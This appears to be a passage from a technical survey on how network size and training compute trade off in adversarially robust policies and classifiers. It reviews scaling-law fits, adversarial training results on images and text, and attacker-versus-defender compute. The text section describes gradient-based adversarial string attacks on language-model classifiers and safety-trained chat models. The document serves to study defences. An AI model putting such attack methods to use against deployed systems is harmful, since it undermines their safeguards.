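$$M^* = G\,C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\,C^{\,a/(a+b)}, \qquad G = \Big(\frac{aA}{bB}\Big)^{1/(a+b)}.$$

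The exponents add up to 1 and determine how network size and the number of samples should grow with the budget. If $a = b$, both grow as the square root of the budget. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the effect of having too small a network shrinks quickly as the network grows, so more of any extra compute should go to samples.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. Let

$$L = 0.2 + \frac{100}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{400}{\sqrt{D}},$$

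with a target loss of 0.4, which means that the policy keeps 60% of its attainable reward under attack.

| Compute per sample (operations) | Samples needed | Total compute, relative to the cheapest | Samples saved by a 1% larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 or less | target out of reach | – | – |
| 360,000 | 144 million | 3.24 | 5% |
| 562,500 | 36 million | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1 million | 16 million | 1.00 | 1% |
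| 2.25 million | 9 million | 1.27 | 0.5% |
| 9 million | 5.76 million | 3.24 | 0.2% |

Increasing network size saves much more training just above the size limit than far above it. Just above the limit, going from 360,000 to 562,500 operations per sample cuts the number of samples needed by three quarters. Far above it, making the network four times as large, from 2.25 to 9 million operations per sample, cuts the number by only 36%. No network reaches the target with 4 million samples or fewer.

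The total compute needed changes slowly near the best split. A network at about half or twice the best size needs 27% more. For example, in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), the fitted best size at the largest budget is about 700 million parameters. A rule of 20 training tokens per parameter would give about 290 million at that budget, yet the fitted loss at that size is within 1% of the best. An engineer therefore doesn't need to find the best size exactly, but that size is also hard to measure because many sizes score nearly the same.

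Large errors in dividing a compute budget still hurt performance. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

### What attacks and simulators add to the cost

With $k$ attack passes per sample, the budget becomes $C = MD(1+k)$. If $k$ is the same for every network size, $C/(1+k)$ replaces $C$ in the solution, and the exponents don't change. In the invented example, a ten-step attack multiplies the compute needed to reach the target by eleven, while the best network size and the number of samples stay the same. If the budget is fixed, the best network size and the number of samples both shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, and the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.56.

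For controllers, training time can increase by much less than elevenfold. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses gradient steps to find the worst disturbance during training. On Walker2d, this raised the training time for the same number of steps from 1.60 to 3.05 hours with PPO and from 1.87 to 5.41 hours with TD3. The PPO version also needed fewer steps to match the nominal performance of ordinary PPO. It did so after 1.48 hours on Walker2d, slightly sooner than PPO itself, but took 2.35 hours on Ant, compared with 1.75 for PPO. Training against an attacker can therefore change both how much a policy learns from each sample and how much compute time each sample takes.

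The exponents do change if larger networks need stronger attacks during training. Suppose that $k$ has to grow in proportion to $M^q$ and is well above 1. The cost is then roughly proportional to $D\,M^{1+q}$, and the same calculation gives

$$M^* \propto C^{\,b/(a+b(1+q))}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,a/(a+b(1+q))}.$$

With $a = b$ and $q = 0.5$, both exponents fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Using 100 times the compute then allows a network 6.3 times as large and 6.3 times as many samples, instead of ten times each. The remaining factor of 2.5 goes to additional attack passes.

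An attack with a fixed number of gradient steps keeps $k$ constant but may not be equally strong against every network. If the attacker is a network that stays the same size while the policy grows, $k$ falls, but the attacker may fail to find the larger policy's weaknesses.

Simulating each sample takes the same amount of compute whatever the policy's size, $N$. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) express this amount as $N_e$, the size of a network that would take as much compute to run. Total compute is then proportional to $(N + N_e)$ times the number of samples, so doubling the network barely changes the total when $N$ is much smaller than $N_e$. They conclude that it is usually inefficient to train a policy that takes much less compute to run than its environment. The Ant policy with 11,000 parameters needs about 22,000 operations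 to choose an action, and the physics simulation probably needs more than that for each step. Small controllers may therefore be too small for their compute budgets even when adversarial robustness isn't a goal.

### Best network sizes without an attacker

The most careful measurements for reinforcement learning come from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (Google DeepMind, October 2026). They trained policies for two games that generate new levels automatically: Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter, and Craftax, in which the agent fights enemies and explores dungeons. They measured network size as training compute per game frame, so $C = MD$ holds exactly.

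They first tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on four network sizes at each of several compute budgets $C$. The best batch size grew with the budget, roughly as $C^{0.39}$ in Starpilot and $C^{0.26}$ in Craftax, while the best learning rate hardly changed. They used these trends to choose the settings for the main experiment.

The main experiment uses equal-compute profiles, a method from Hoffmann and colleagues:

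1. Fix a compute budget $C$.
2. Train networks of several widths, each for $C/M$ frames, so that a network twice as expensive per frame trains on half as many frames.
3. Fit a parabola to the final scores plotted against $\log M$. Its peak marks the best size for that budget.
4. Repeat with larger budgets and fit a power law to the peaks.

Zheng and colleagues ran each combination of size and budget ten times with different random seeds. They fitted the power law to five budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations and used it to predict the best size at $10^{18}$.

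| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best compute per frame grows as | $C^{0.44}$ | $C^{0.43}$ |
| Best number of frames grows as | $C^{0.56}$ | $C^{0.57}$ |
| Predicted best size at $10^{18}$ operations | 485 million per frame | 27.3 million per frame |
| Measured best size | 369 million per frame | 26.5 million per frame |

With a hundred times the compute budget, the optimal network uses about 7.5 times as much compute per frame and trains on about 13 times as many frames. The predicted network size for Starpilot was 31% too high, but a network of that size still performed almost as well as the best one, as expected when performance changes little near the optimal size.

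The exponents for the two games are nearly equal, but the best network sizes differ. At $10^{18}$ operations, the best Starpilot network uses 14 times as much compute per frame as the best Craftax network and trains on about 2.7 billion frames, compared with 38 billion for the Craftax network. So an engineer can't work out the right split for a new task from an exponent alone and needs at least one measurement on that task.

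### Measuring progress with Elo

Episode reward is an awkward unit for these curves because a small gain in skill may double the score at one stage of a game and barely change it at another. Zheng and colleagues instead used Elo, the rating system from chess, although their games have only one player. They ran every trained policy on the same 1,024 reserved levels and compared the policies in pairs. The policy with the higher reward on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They then fitted ratings to all the win rates and set the rating of a random policy to zero.

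Elo rose by 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax. Leads of that size correspond to winning about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. Extrapolating the trend to $10^{19}$ operations overestimated the ratings by about 80 points in both games. The Craftax policy trained with that budget still reached 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, but it used 135 billion frames, while the earlier policy used 4 billion.

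Elo has an important drawback for attacked policies because it records which policy wins each level but not by how much. A robot that walks slightly faster than its rival from nine starting positions but falls over from the tenth wins 90% of the comparisons, even though someone who cares about rare, severe failures would prefer the rival.

### A stretch where the smaller network wins

In Craftax, the best network size doesn't always grow with the compute budget. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks and found that the larger did better at $10^{14}$ operations, the smaller at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger again at $10^{15}$.

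They suspect that this happens because of the order in which the agent learns its skills. It first learns to defeat enemies, and later learns to enter the dungeon, which earns more. On the way there it stops fighting, because the first door is always open. A policy that swaps one skill for another doesn't need extra capacity, so the smaller network benefits from the additional frames it can train on with the same compute. The success rates fit this account, because entries into the dungeon rise at the budget where the smaller network overtakes the larger one. The explanation remains a conjecture, but the result shows that a trend can look smooth over several orders of magnitude and still reverse in the middle.

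### Earlier estimates

Hilton and colleagues had found a wider range of exponents in 2023. The best parameter count grew as $C^{0.40}$ to $C^{0.65}$ in three simple video games, and as about $C^{0.76}$ in a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. To avoid the uneven reward scale, they measured a policy by its intrinsic performance $I$, the least compute with which any network in the same family reaches the same reward. They fitted it with

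$$I^{-\beta} = \Big(\frac{N_c}{N}\Big)^{\alpha_N} + \Big(\frac{E_c}{D}\Big)^{\alpha_E},$$

where $D$ is the number of environment steps and the other symbols, apart from $N$, are fitted constants. This has the same structure as the loss formula, with a size term and a training term that add up.

When Hilton and colleagues varied network width on StarPilot, their exponent for size was 0.65 on the easy setting and 0.54 on the hard one, noticeably above the 0.44 that Zheng and colleagues later found. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Hilton and colleagues took the scores for smaller budgets from checkpoints of one long run, while Zheng and colleagues trained separately for each budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that in language models, a checkpoint from a longer run scores worse than a run planned to stop at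 that point. Using checkpoints therefore makes short runs look less useful than they are, and the fitted exponent for size comes out too high. The two StarPilot experiments also used different algorithms and measures of size, so the learning rate may not account for the whole gap. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on their exact exponents.

Their most useful result for attacked policies concerns delayed rewards. They built a task in which a network labels handwritten digits and varied how many later rewards the algorithm credited to each label. A longer horizon made the training signal noisier. The number of samples needed for 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the horizon, and lengthening the horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the best network size, not its exponent. An attacker that only made the training signal noisier might similarly increase the compute needed to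 train every policy without changing how best to divide a growing budget.

### Network size against repeated updates

Compute can also go to extra updates on stored samples. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) kept the network size constant and found that more updates per sample reduced the new experience needed to reach a given reward but increased the total compute.

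Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, then varied the network size as well. They trained simulated robots with networks between 256 and 4,096 units wide and with one to eight updates per sample. The number of new samples needed to reach a chosen reward followed

$$D_J = D_{\min} + \Big(\frac{u}{\sigma}\Big)^{\alpha} + \Big(\frac{w}{N}\Big)^{\beta},$$

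where $\sigma$ is the number of updates per sample and $u$, $w$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This is a substitution curve for nominal performance. A larger network can make up for fewer updates, but neither can reduce the requirement below $D_{\min}$.

Increasing only the number of updates required 26% more data on average than the best combination of updates and network size, and increasing only the network size required 11% more. Fu and colleagues found many combinations that worked about equally well and recommend enlarging the network while raising the number of updates slightly.

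Fu and colleagues also found that small networks fail in a way that more training doesn't fix. The algorithms they studied train a network to predict future rewards, using its own predictions as part of the training target. In a small network, an update that improves the prediction for one situation tends to disturb the predictions for others, which makes later targets worse. To test this explanation, they trained separate networks only to copy the targets. Even a wide copy had high errors on new data when the targets came from a small network, while narrower copies did well when the targets came from a wide one. Liang and colleagues replace the attacker with worst-case value estimates that are also trained on their own predictions, so small policies might have the same problem there.

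### Why the exponents could change under attack

Under attack, all five constants in the loss formula may be different. A change in $A$ alone would alter the best network size at a given budget, but not the exponent that sets how fast that size grows with the budget. On an extreme reading of the universal law of robustness, a network with $d$ inputs would have to be $d$ times as large to get the same size term under attack as it has without one. If $a = b$, the best network would then be $\sqrt{d}$ times as large at every budget. For Ant, which has 111 inputs, it would be 10.5 times as large and trained on 10.5 times fewer samples, but its size would still grow as the square root of the budget.

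The exponents change only if the returns to size or training diminish at a different rate. If attacks cut $a$ from 0.5 to 0.25 and left $b$ at 0.5, the best size would grow as $C^{0.67}$ instead of $C^{0.5}$. With a hundred times the compute, the best network would then be 22 times as large but train on only 4.6 times as many samples. Size would grow faster even though each doubling of the network helps less, because the size term shrinks so slowly that it takes a much larger network to keep it in balance with the training term. If $b$ fell to 0.25 and $a$ stayed at 0.5, the two growth factors would be reversed.

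Studies of classifiers give some reason to expect a change. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that extra compute improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the exponent for network size fell from 0.73 to 0.56 when they used better synthetic training images. The quality of the attacker might change the exponent too, because the attacker produces part of the data in adversarial training.

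The formula may be wrong for policies. It assumes that more training never hurts, but the Hopper policy became weaker under attack late in its training. If the policy and attacker cycle through the same strategies, a single curve of equal performance no longer describes robust performance. An attacker that keeps changing tactics might also make a policy repeatedly swap one skill for another, as the Craftax agent did once.

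The floor $E$ may also depend on the policy's design, since memory protected the grid-world agent of Zhang and colleagues in a setting where extra parameters could not have. Experiments on networks without memory could therefore produce a high floor that no compute budget would lower, though adding memory might.

### An equal-compute experiment with an attacker

Experimenters could measure the exponents under attack by adapting the equal-compute method to a task such as Ant. They would fix the attack budget and use one family of networks with memory, varying only the width. Five compute budgets, seven widths and ten random seeds would require 350 training runs. The same grid without attacks would give the nominal exponents for comparison.

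The compute budget would have to include everything training uses: the policy's own passes, the attacker's training and the simulation. The simulation could easily use most of it. For the small Ant policy, one forward and backward pass on each of 10 million samples takes only about $7 \times 10^{11}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the smallest budget in the main experiment of Zheng and colleagues.

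Each width and budget would need its own learning rate and batch size. Any robustness penalty would also need its own weight, since the best weight rose with width in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wu and colleagues. Every run would need a learning-rate schedule planned for its length. The experimenters should also repeat part of the grid with stronger training attacks. If large networks gained more from these attacks than small ones, $k$ would have to grow with size, and a grid with constant $k$ would underestimate what large networks can do.

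Testing the finished policies is harder than training them. The attackers must be new and equally thorough for every network size. Otherwise, a large network might look robust only because it was harder to attack with the same effort. Zhang and colleagues tested each policy with at least 100 attackers. Matching that minimum would take 35,000 attackers for the full grid, or 3,500 if only the median policy for each combination of width and budget were tested.

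The results should include the reward under attack as well as Elo, so that rare collapses remain visible. The experimenters could also check the power law by fitting it without the largest budget and testing whether it predicts the best network size at that budget. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run such an experiment on policies.

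## Experiments on classifiers that vary size and adversarial training together

Researchers have varied network size and adversarial training together on image and text classifiers, but not yet on controllers. A classifier's mistake on one input doesn't change the next input, so these results do not describe robots or game players. They are still the closest available measurements of how far a larger network can replace longer adversarial training, and vice versa.

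Most of the image experiments use CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255. Scores usually come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients. *RobustBench*, a leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023.

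### A power law with a tiny exponent

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks from the WideResNet family, a group of convolutional networks that come in many depths and widths. Theirs had between 36 and 266 million parameters. They also varied the number of attack steps during training (from 1 to 10), the length of training (100 or 400 epochs), the loss, the activation function and whether the training data included a million synthetic images. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the best network in each bin and fitted

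$$\text{accuracy under AutoAttack (\%)} = 50.86 \times F^{\,0.01},$$

where $F$ is the training compute. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that scaling compute is neither an effective nor an efficient way to make classifiers robust.

The curve probably reflects their training data more than compute. One of their runs trained a WideResNet-70-16 network for 400 epochs with ten-step attacks and the million synthetic images, and reached 59.92%. Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69% with the same architecture in 2023, training for 2,000 epochs, five times as long, on far more synthetic images of higher quality. On the fitted curve, that improvement would take about 15 million times the compute. Even with an exponent of 0.014, which also rounds to 0.01, it would take more than 100,000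 times the compute.

Details of the recipe also mattered a lot. The run that reached 59.92% was meant to reproduce a published result of 63.58%, and Debenedetti and colleagues could not explain the gap despite carefully checking their code and settings. According to their curve, closing that 3.7-point gap would take nearly 400 times the compute.

They also trained a statistical model to predict a network's robustness from its settings. The most useful predictors were the synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Without synthetic images, the choice of loss and averaging weights during training strongly affected robustness. With synthetic images, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more, which suggests that a larger network needs more varied data before its size improves robustness.

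### A formula that includes the quality of the data

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data much more widely. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and, with rare exceptions, used each image only once. The images came from seven generator settings with Fréchet Inception Distances (FIDs) from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero for a perfect match.

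They extended the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues so that two of its terms depend on the FID, written here as $q$. With the fitted constants, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The loss $L$ combines performance on clean and attacked images. Poorer images raise the last term, which is the floor on the loss. The formula also predicted the results for two sets of images that had played no part in the fit.

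The exponents for size and data are almost equal, so the best network size and number of images grow at nearly the same rate, as $C^{0.48}$ and $C^{0.52}$. Both are close to the square-root growth that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models trained without attacks. At least for these images, a larger budget for adversarial training should increase network size and the number of images in about the same proportion.

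Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 forward passes' worth of computation per image for adversarial training with a ten-step attack, compared with 3 for ordinary training. This ratio of 9 is lower than the 11 that a simple count of passes gives, because an attack step needs the gradient with respect to only the image, not the weights.

A second fit predicts accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack from the loss $L$, as $1.2575 - 0.7496L$. The predictions in the table combine the two fits and assume the best split between size and data at every budget. The first row uses the compute of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run, a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

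| Training compute | Best generator (FID 1.65) | Perfect synthetic images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| 10 times as much | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 times as much | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| 1 million times as much | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The network trained in that largest run, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. This is close to the prediction, although AutoAttack scores tend to be about one point lower than those under the 40-step attack. The lower rows are extrapolations far beyond any experiment, but they show why Bartoldson and colleagues consider it impractical to solve the problem by scaling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to the 90% ceiling would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in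 2024.

According to the table, perfect images at the current compute budget would add 4.6 points, more than the 2.4 points from using ten times the compute with the current generator.

### How far training can replace size

The same formula implies a performance ceiling for each network size. With the best generator and unlimited training, a network with 6 million parameters would level off at about 72% and one with 79 million at about 77%. The smallest network therefore could not match the 73.7% record with any amount of training.

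The true ceilings for small networks are probably lower. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula without the runs in which networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million high-quality images. Those networks did worse than the formula predicts because they were too small to fit so much data. Including the runs changed the fitted constants only slightly, but they are the runs in which long training was supposed to make up for a small network, so the formula overestimates how well it can.

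Substituting longer training for network size works well closer to the best size. Halving the network requires training on roughly 2.2 times as many images, which raises total compute by only about 10%. The smaller network also takes less compute to run afterwards, so the trade is often worthwhile.

Wang and colleagues set the earlier record with a network of 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training compute to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images. The smaller network reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Here, more training was a better use of compute than more parameters, although the smaller network was also deeper and narrower and was trained on a somewhat different set of synthetic images.

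### Attacked images that people also misread

The ceiling near 90% might be an artefact of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for an explanation in the images. Their record-setting network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify those attacked images, and the three people later classified the original versions.

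If people would also have recognised every attacked image that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. In some of the remaining images, the attack had hidden the object. In others, it had made the picture a convincing example of another class. A classifier that gave such a picture its original label would be counted as correct even though the label no longer fits.

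The human error rate of about 10% overstates the number of spoiled images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. People also made mistakes on the original versions of the 2,629 images, so some were hard to recognise before any attack. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

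The study is small, and its participants belonged to the team whose formula predicted the ceiling. The attack also targeted only one network, and an attack on a less robust network would probably invalidate fewer labels. The match between the human score of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of 89.8% could therefore be partly a coincidence. But some of the attacked images can be seen to no longer show the labelled object, and a larger network or more training cannot correct those labels.

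### A larger network or longer training at the same cost

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, come closest to testing the two methods side by side. They adversarially trained two vision transformers, ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2, on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images. The relative training time in the table is calculated from their training speeds, 10.34 updates per second for ViT-B/2 and 3.18 for ViT-L/2.

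| Network | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With about three times the compute, the larger network gained 0.9 points and longer training gained 1.2. The 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the table appears to give one run per setting. At this budget, the two uses of extra compute were about equally good, as expected near the best split between network size and training length.

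Doing both worked much better. The last run used 10,000 epochs instead of 6,000, so this isn't a clean two-by-two comparison, but the gains can be compared per doubling of training length. The smaller network gained about 0.8 points per doubling and the larger one about 1.2. Returns usually diminish as training gets longer, so the longer run probably doesn't fully explain the larger network's advantage. This is some of the best evidence that size and adversarial training complement each other, though it comes from only four networks.

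The final score of 74.97% is 3.9 points above the leaderboard entry that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, but only 1.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. Using 16 times the compute of the base run raised accuracy by 3.7 points, so accuracy still improves slowly even when network size and adversarial training increase together.

Architecture affects how much robustness a given amount of compute produces. ViT-B/2 needs 21.9 billion operations per image, 44% fewer than the 38.8 billion that WideResNet-70-16 needs by the same count. After 2,000 epochs each, ViT-B/2 was slightly more robust (71.31% compared with 70.69%), despite having about a third of the parameters.

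As with the gesture-recognition networks, each architecture had to be tuned separately. With the optimizer that works for WideResNets, the transformer reached only 75% accuracy even on clean images. The best weight on the robustness part of the loss was 3 for the transformer and 5 for the WideResNet. Using the convolutional network's training settings for both would have made transformers look unsuitable for robust training, a conclusion earlier researchers had drawn for small datasets.

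Wu and colleagues separated the effect of data variety from that of training length by training ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different shares of synthetic images. Accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 56.9% with only the 50,000 original photographs to 73.8% with 90% synthetic images. Network size and number of epochs were the same in both cases, so the 17-point gain came from seeing new images rather than repeated ones. Larger networks and longer training added only a few points in the same study. Repeated adversarial training on a small dataset can also cause robust overfitting, which new images help to prevent.

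### Why resistance to noise and masks is weaker evidence

A more recent study reports a much larger benefit from size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of a model's correctly classified images that it misclassifies once they are attacked. On average, this rate was 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters and 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data.

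None of the six kinds of attack in that average is tailored to a particular network's weaknesses. They include random noise, geometric masks over the picture, blur and similar corruptions, and drawings or other artistic versions of the same objects. Such tests can overstate robustness, as they did for the Ant policy, which withstood random noise but not a learned attacker.

The models also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality, and those with more parameters tend to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so the two slopes can't be read as separate effects. Some models with carefully selected data did better than others with far more images. DINOv2-G had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, although two other models had trained on about 155 times as much data. The trend also doesn't include adversarial training, so it can't show whether size replaces such training.

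In a smaller experiment that does involve training against an attack, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of ResNet50 on pictures covered with geometric masks. The networks learned to cope with masks in new shapes but not in new colours. Training against one family of attacks again helped mainly against attacks from that family.

### Text classifiers before adversarial training

The main experiment on text is from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025). They turned language models into classifiers with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text, which makes them unusually suitable for studying the effect of size. The experiment also includes Qwen2.5, a newer family, tested at sizes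 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The attacker adds a short string to the text to change the model's answer without changing the correct answer. The weakest attack tries random strings. The strongest uses the model's gradients to improve the string over many rounds, separately for each text. A third attack searches for a string without using gradients.

Before adversarial training, size did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task of choosing the longer of two words, size made no clear difference. Size made less difference in Qwen2.5 and gave no benefit on spam.

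These tasks were easy enough that even small models usually classified clean text well, so a lack of basic skill doesn't explain most of the results. In another test, larger Qwen2.5 chat models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but those models had already received safety training. Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it, and their adversarial training experiments support that explanation.

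### Fewer attacked examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 texts using the current model, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With enough rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

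Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer samples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required much more. Larger models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but adversarial training did not widen the gap. Even the smallest model was large enough to reach the target robustness on these text tasks, whereas small networks have a lower maximum robustness in the image results.

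Canale (2026) quantified the tradeoff in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. Canale, an independent researcher, reanalysed the public data from Howe and colleagues and registered the method before examining the outcomes. The main analysis covers eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters on the spam task, with two training runs per size. It measures the compute that adversarial training, including the search for attacks, needs to reduce the gradient attack's success rate to 10% or less. The model must also stay at or below that rate at the next measurement and keep its accuracy on clean text within two points of its starting value.

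All 16 runs reached the target. The compute they needed grew as

$$C_{\text{defence}} \propto N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model 100 times larger therefore needs $100^{0.60}$, or about 16 times, the compute for its defence. The number of training examples falls as $N^{-0.42}$, so the same model needs only about a seventh as many. Each example costs roughly 100 times as much, which gives 14 times the compute and agrees well with the direct estimate. The result has the same direction as the finding of Howe and colleagues. It is not independent confirmation, though, because both use the same training runs.

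For other tasks, Canale found lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence compute for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 16 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 5 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 6 times |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 10 times |

All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to size. On spam, a model 100 times larger needs 100 times the pretraining compute but only 16 times the defence compute. Defence compute falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, so Canale classifies the result as one in which scaling helps. The small model is still the better choice for someone who only wants a robust spam filter with the least compute.

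The estimated exponent stays well below 1 under reasonable changes to the analysis. Leaving out one model size at a time gives exponents from 0.55 to 0.66, and using different attack strengths and target levels gives exponents from 0.47 to 0.60. But individual measurements typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8, and two runs per size are too few to measure that spread precisely.

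A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with size. To limit compute, Howe and colleagues used 60 rounds for the smallest model and 5 for the largest. The training attack grew stronger over those rounds, so small models were trained against weak attacks for many rounds, while large ones were trained against strong attacks almost from the start. This probably overstated the compute needed to defend the small models, in which case the true exponent is higher than 0.60. The four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, give an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the true exponent is above 0.60.

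The quality of the training attack mattered more than model size or training length. When Howe and colleagues trained models only against random strings, the gradient attack's success rate stayed above 10% at every model size. The lowest rates on the four tasks were between 15% and 35%. More rounds might have lowered them further, but within the range tested, neither more parameters nor more rounds made up for a weak training attack.

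### New attacks and attackers with more compute

Larger models had an advantage when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia on strings placed at the end of a text, then tested strings placed 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, robustness did not transfer well at any model size. Size seems to widen the range of attacks that a defence covers only slightly.

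In one case, training against random strings, small models benefited much more than large ones. The gradient attack's success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple defences are enough to bring the success rate down from near 100%, but that a model that is already fairly robust needs a more sophisticated defence, which it can't learn from random strings.

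An attacker can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as adversarial training continues. On a log-log plot, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would mean the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much as before.

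The curves shift in the defender's favour as models grow, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently large model might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. None of the models they studied had reached that point. The comparison covers only one kind of adversarial training, and they point out that finding adversarial examples more efficiently could change the slopes.

### From classifiers to controllers

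The attack used in training very likely matters for controllers too. Hopper policies trained against weak gradient attacks did worse under strong attacks than ordinarily trained ones, and robot models trained against one kind of patch failed against another. The image experiments also support using varied training attacks and fresh data.

It is plausible that larger controllers also learn more from each attacked example, since Fu and colleagues found this for nominal performance in their experiments. The effect on compute could be quite different, however, because text classifiers use nearly all their compute per example on the network, while a small controller may use most of it on the simulator.

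Suppose a controller followed the same rule as the spam classifiers, with the number of samples falling as $N^{-0.42}$. If simulating a step costs as much as running a network of $N_e$ parameters, the total compute is proportional to

$$(N + N_e)\,N^{-0.42},$$

which is lowest at $N = 0.42\,N_e/0.58$, or about $0.72\,N_e$. Take a policy with 11,000 parameters and a simulator as expensive as a network with a million. Enlarging the policy to 720,000 parameters would then cut the samples by 83% and the total compute by about 70%. The exponent is borrowed and the simulator's cost is invented, so this is not a forecast for any real robot. It does show that the same sample savings can waste compute on a text classifier and save it on a controller.

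The exponents and ceilings measured on these text classifiers should not be applied to controllers. The Pythia models had learned from about 300 billion words or word fragments before adversarial training began, and the Qwen2.5 models from about 18 trillion, whereas most controllers in these studies start from random weights. The smallest classifier also has about 700 times as many parameters as the Ant policy, so applying the classifiers' exponents to Ant would mean extrapolating far below the measured range.

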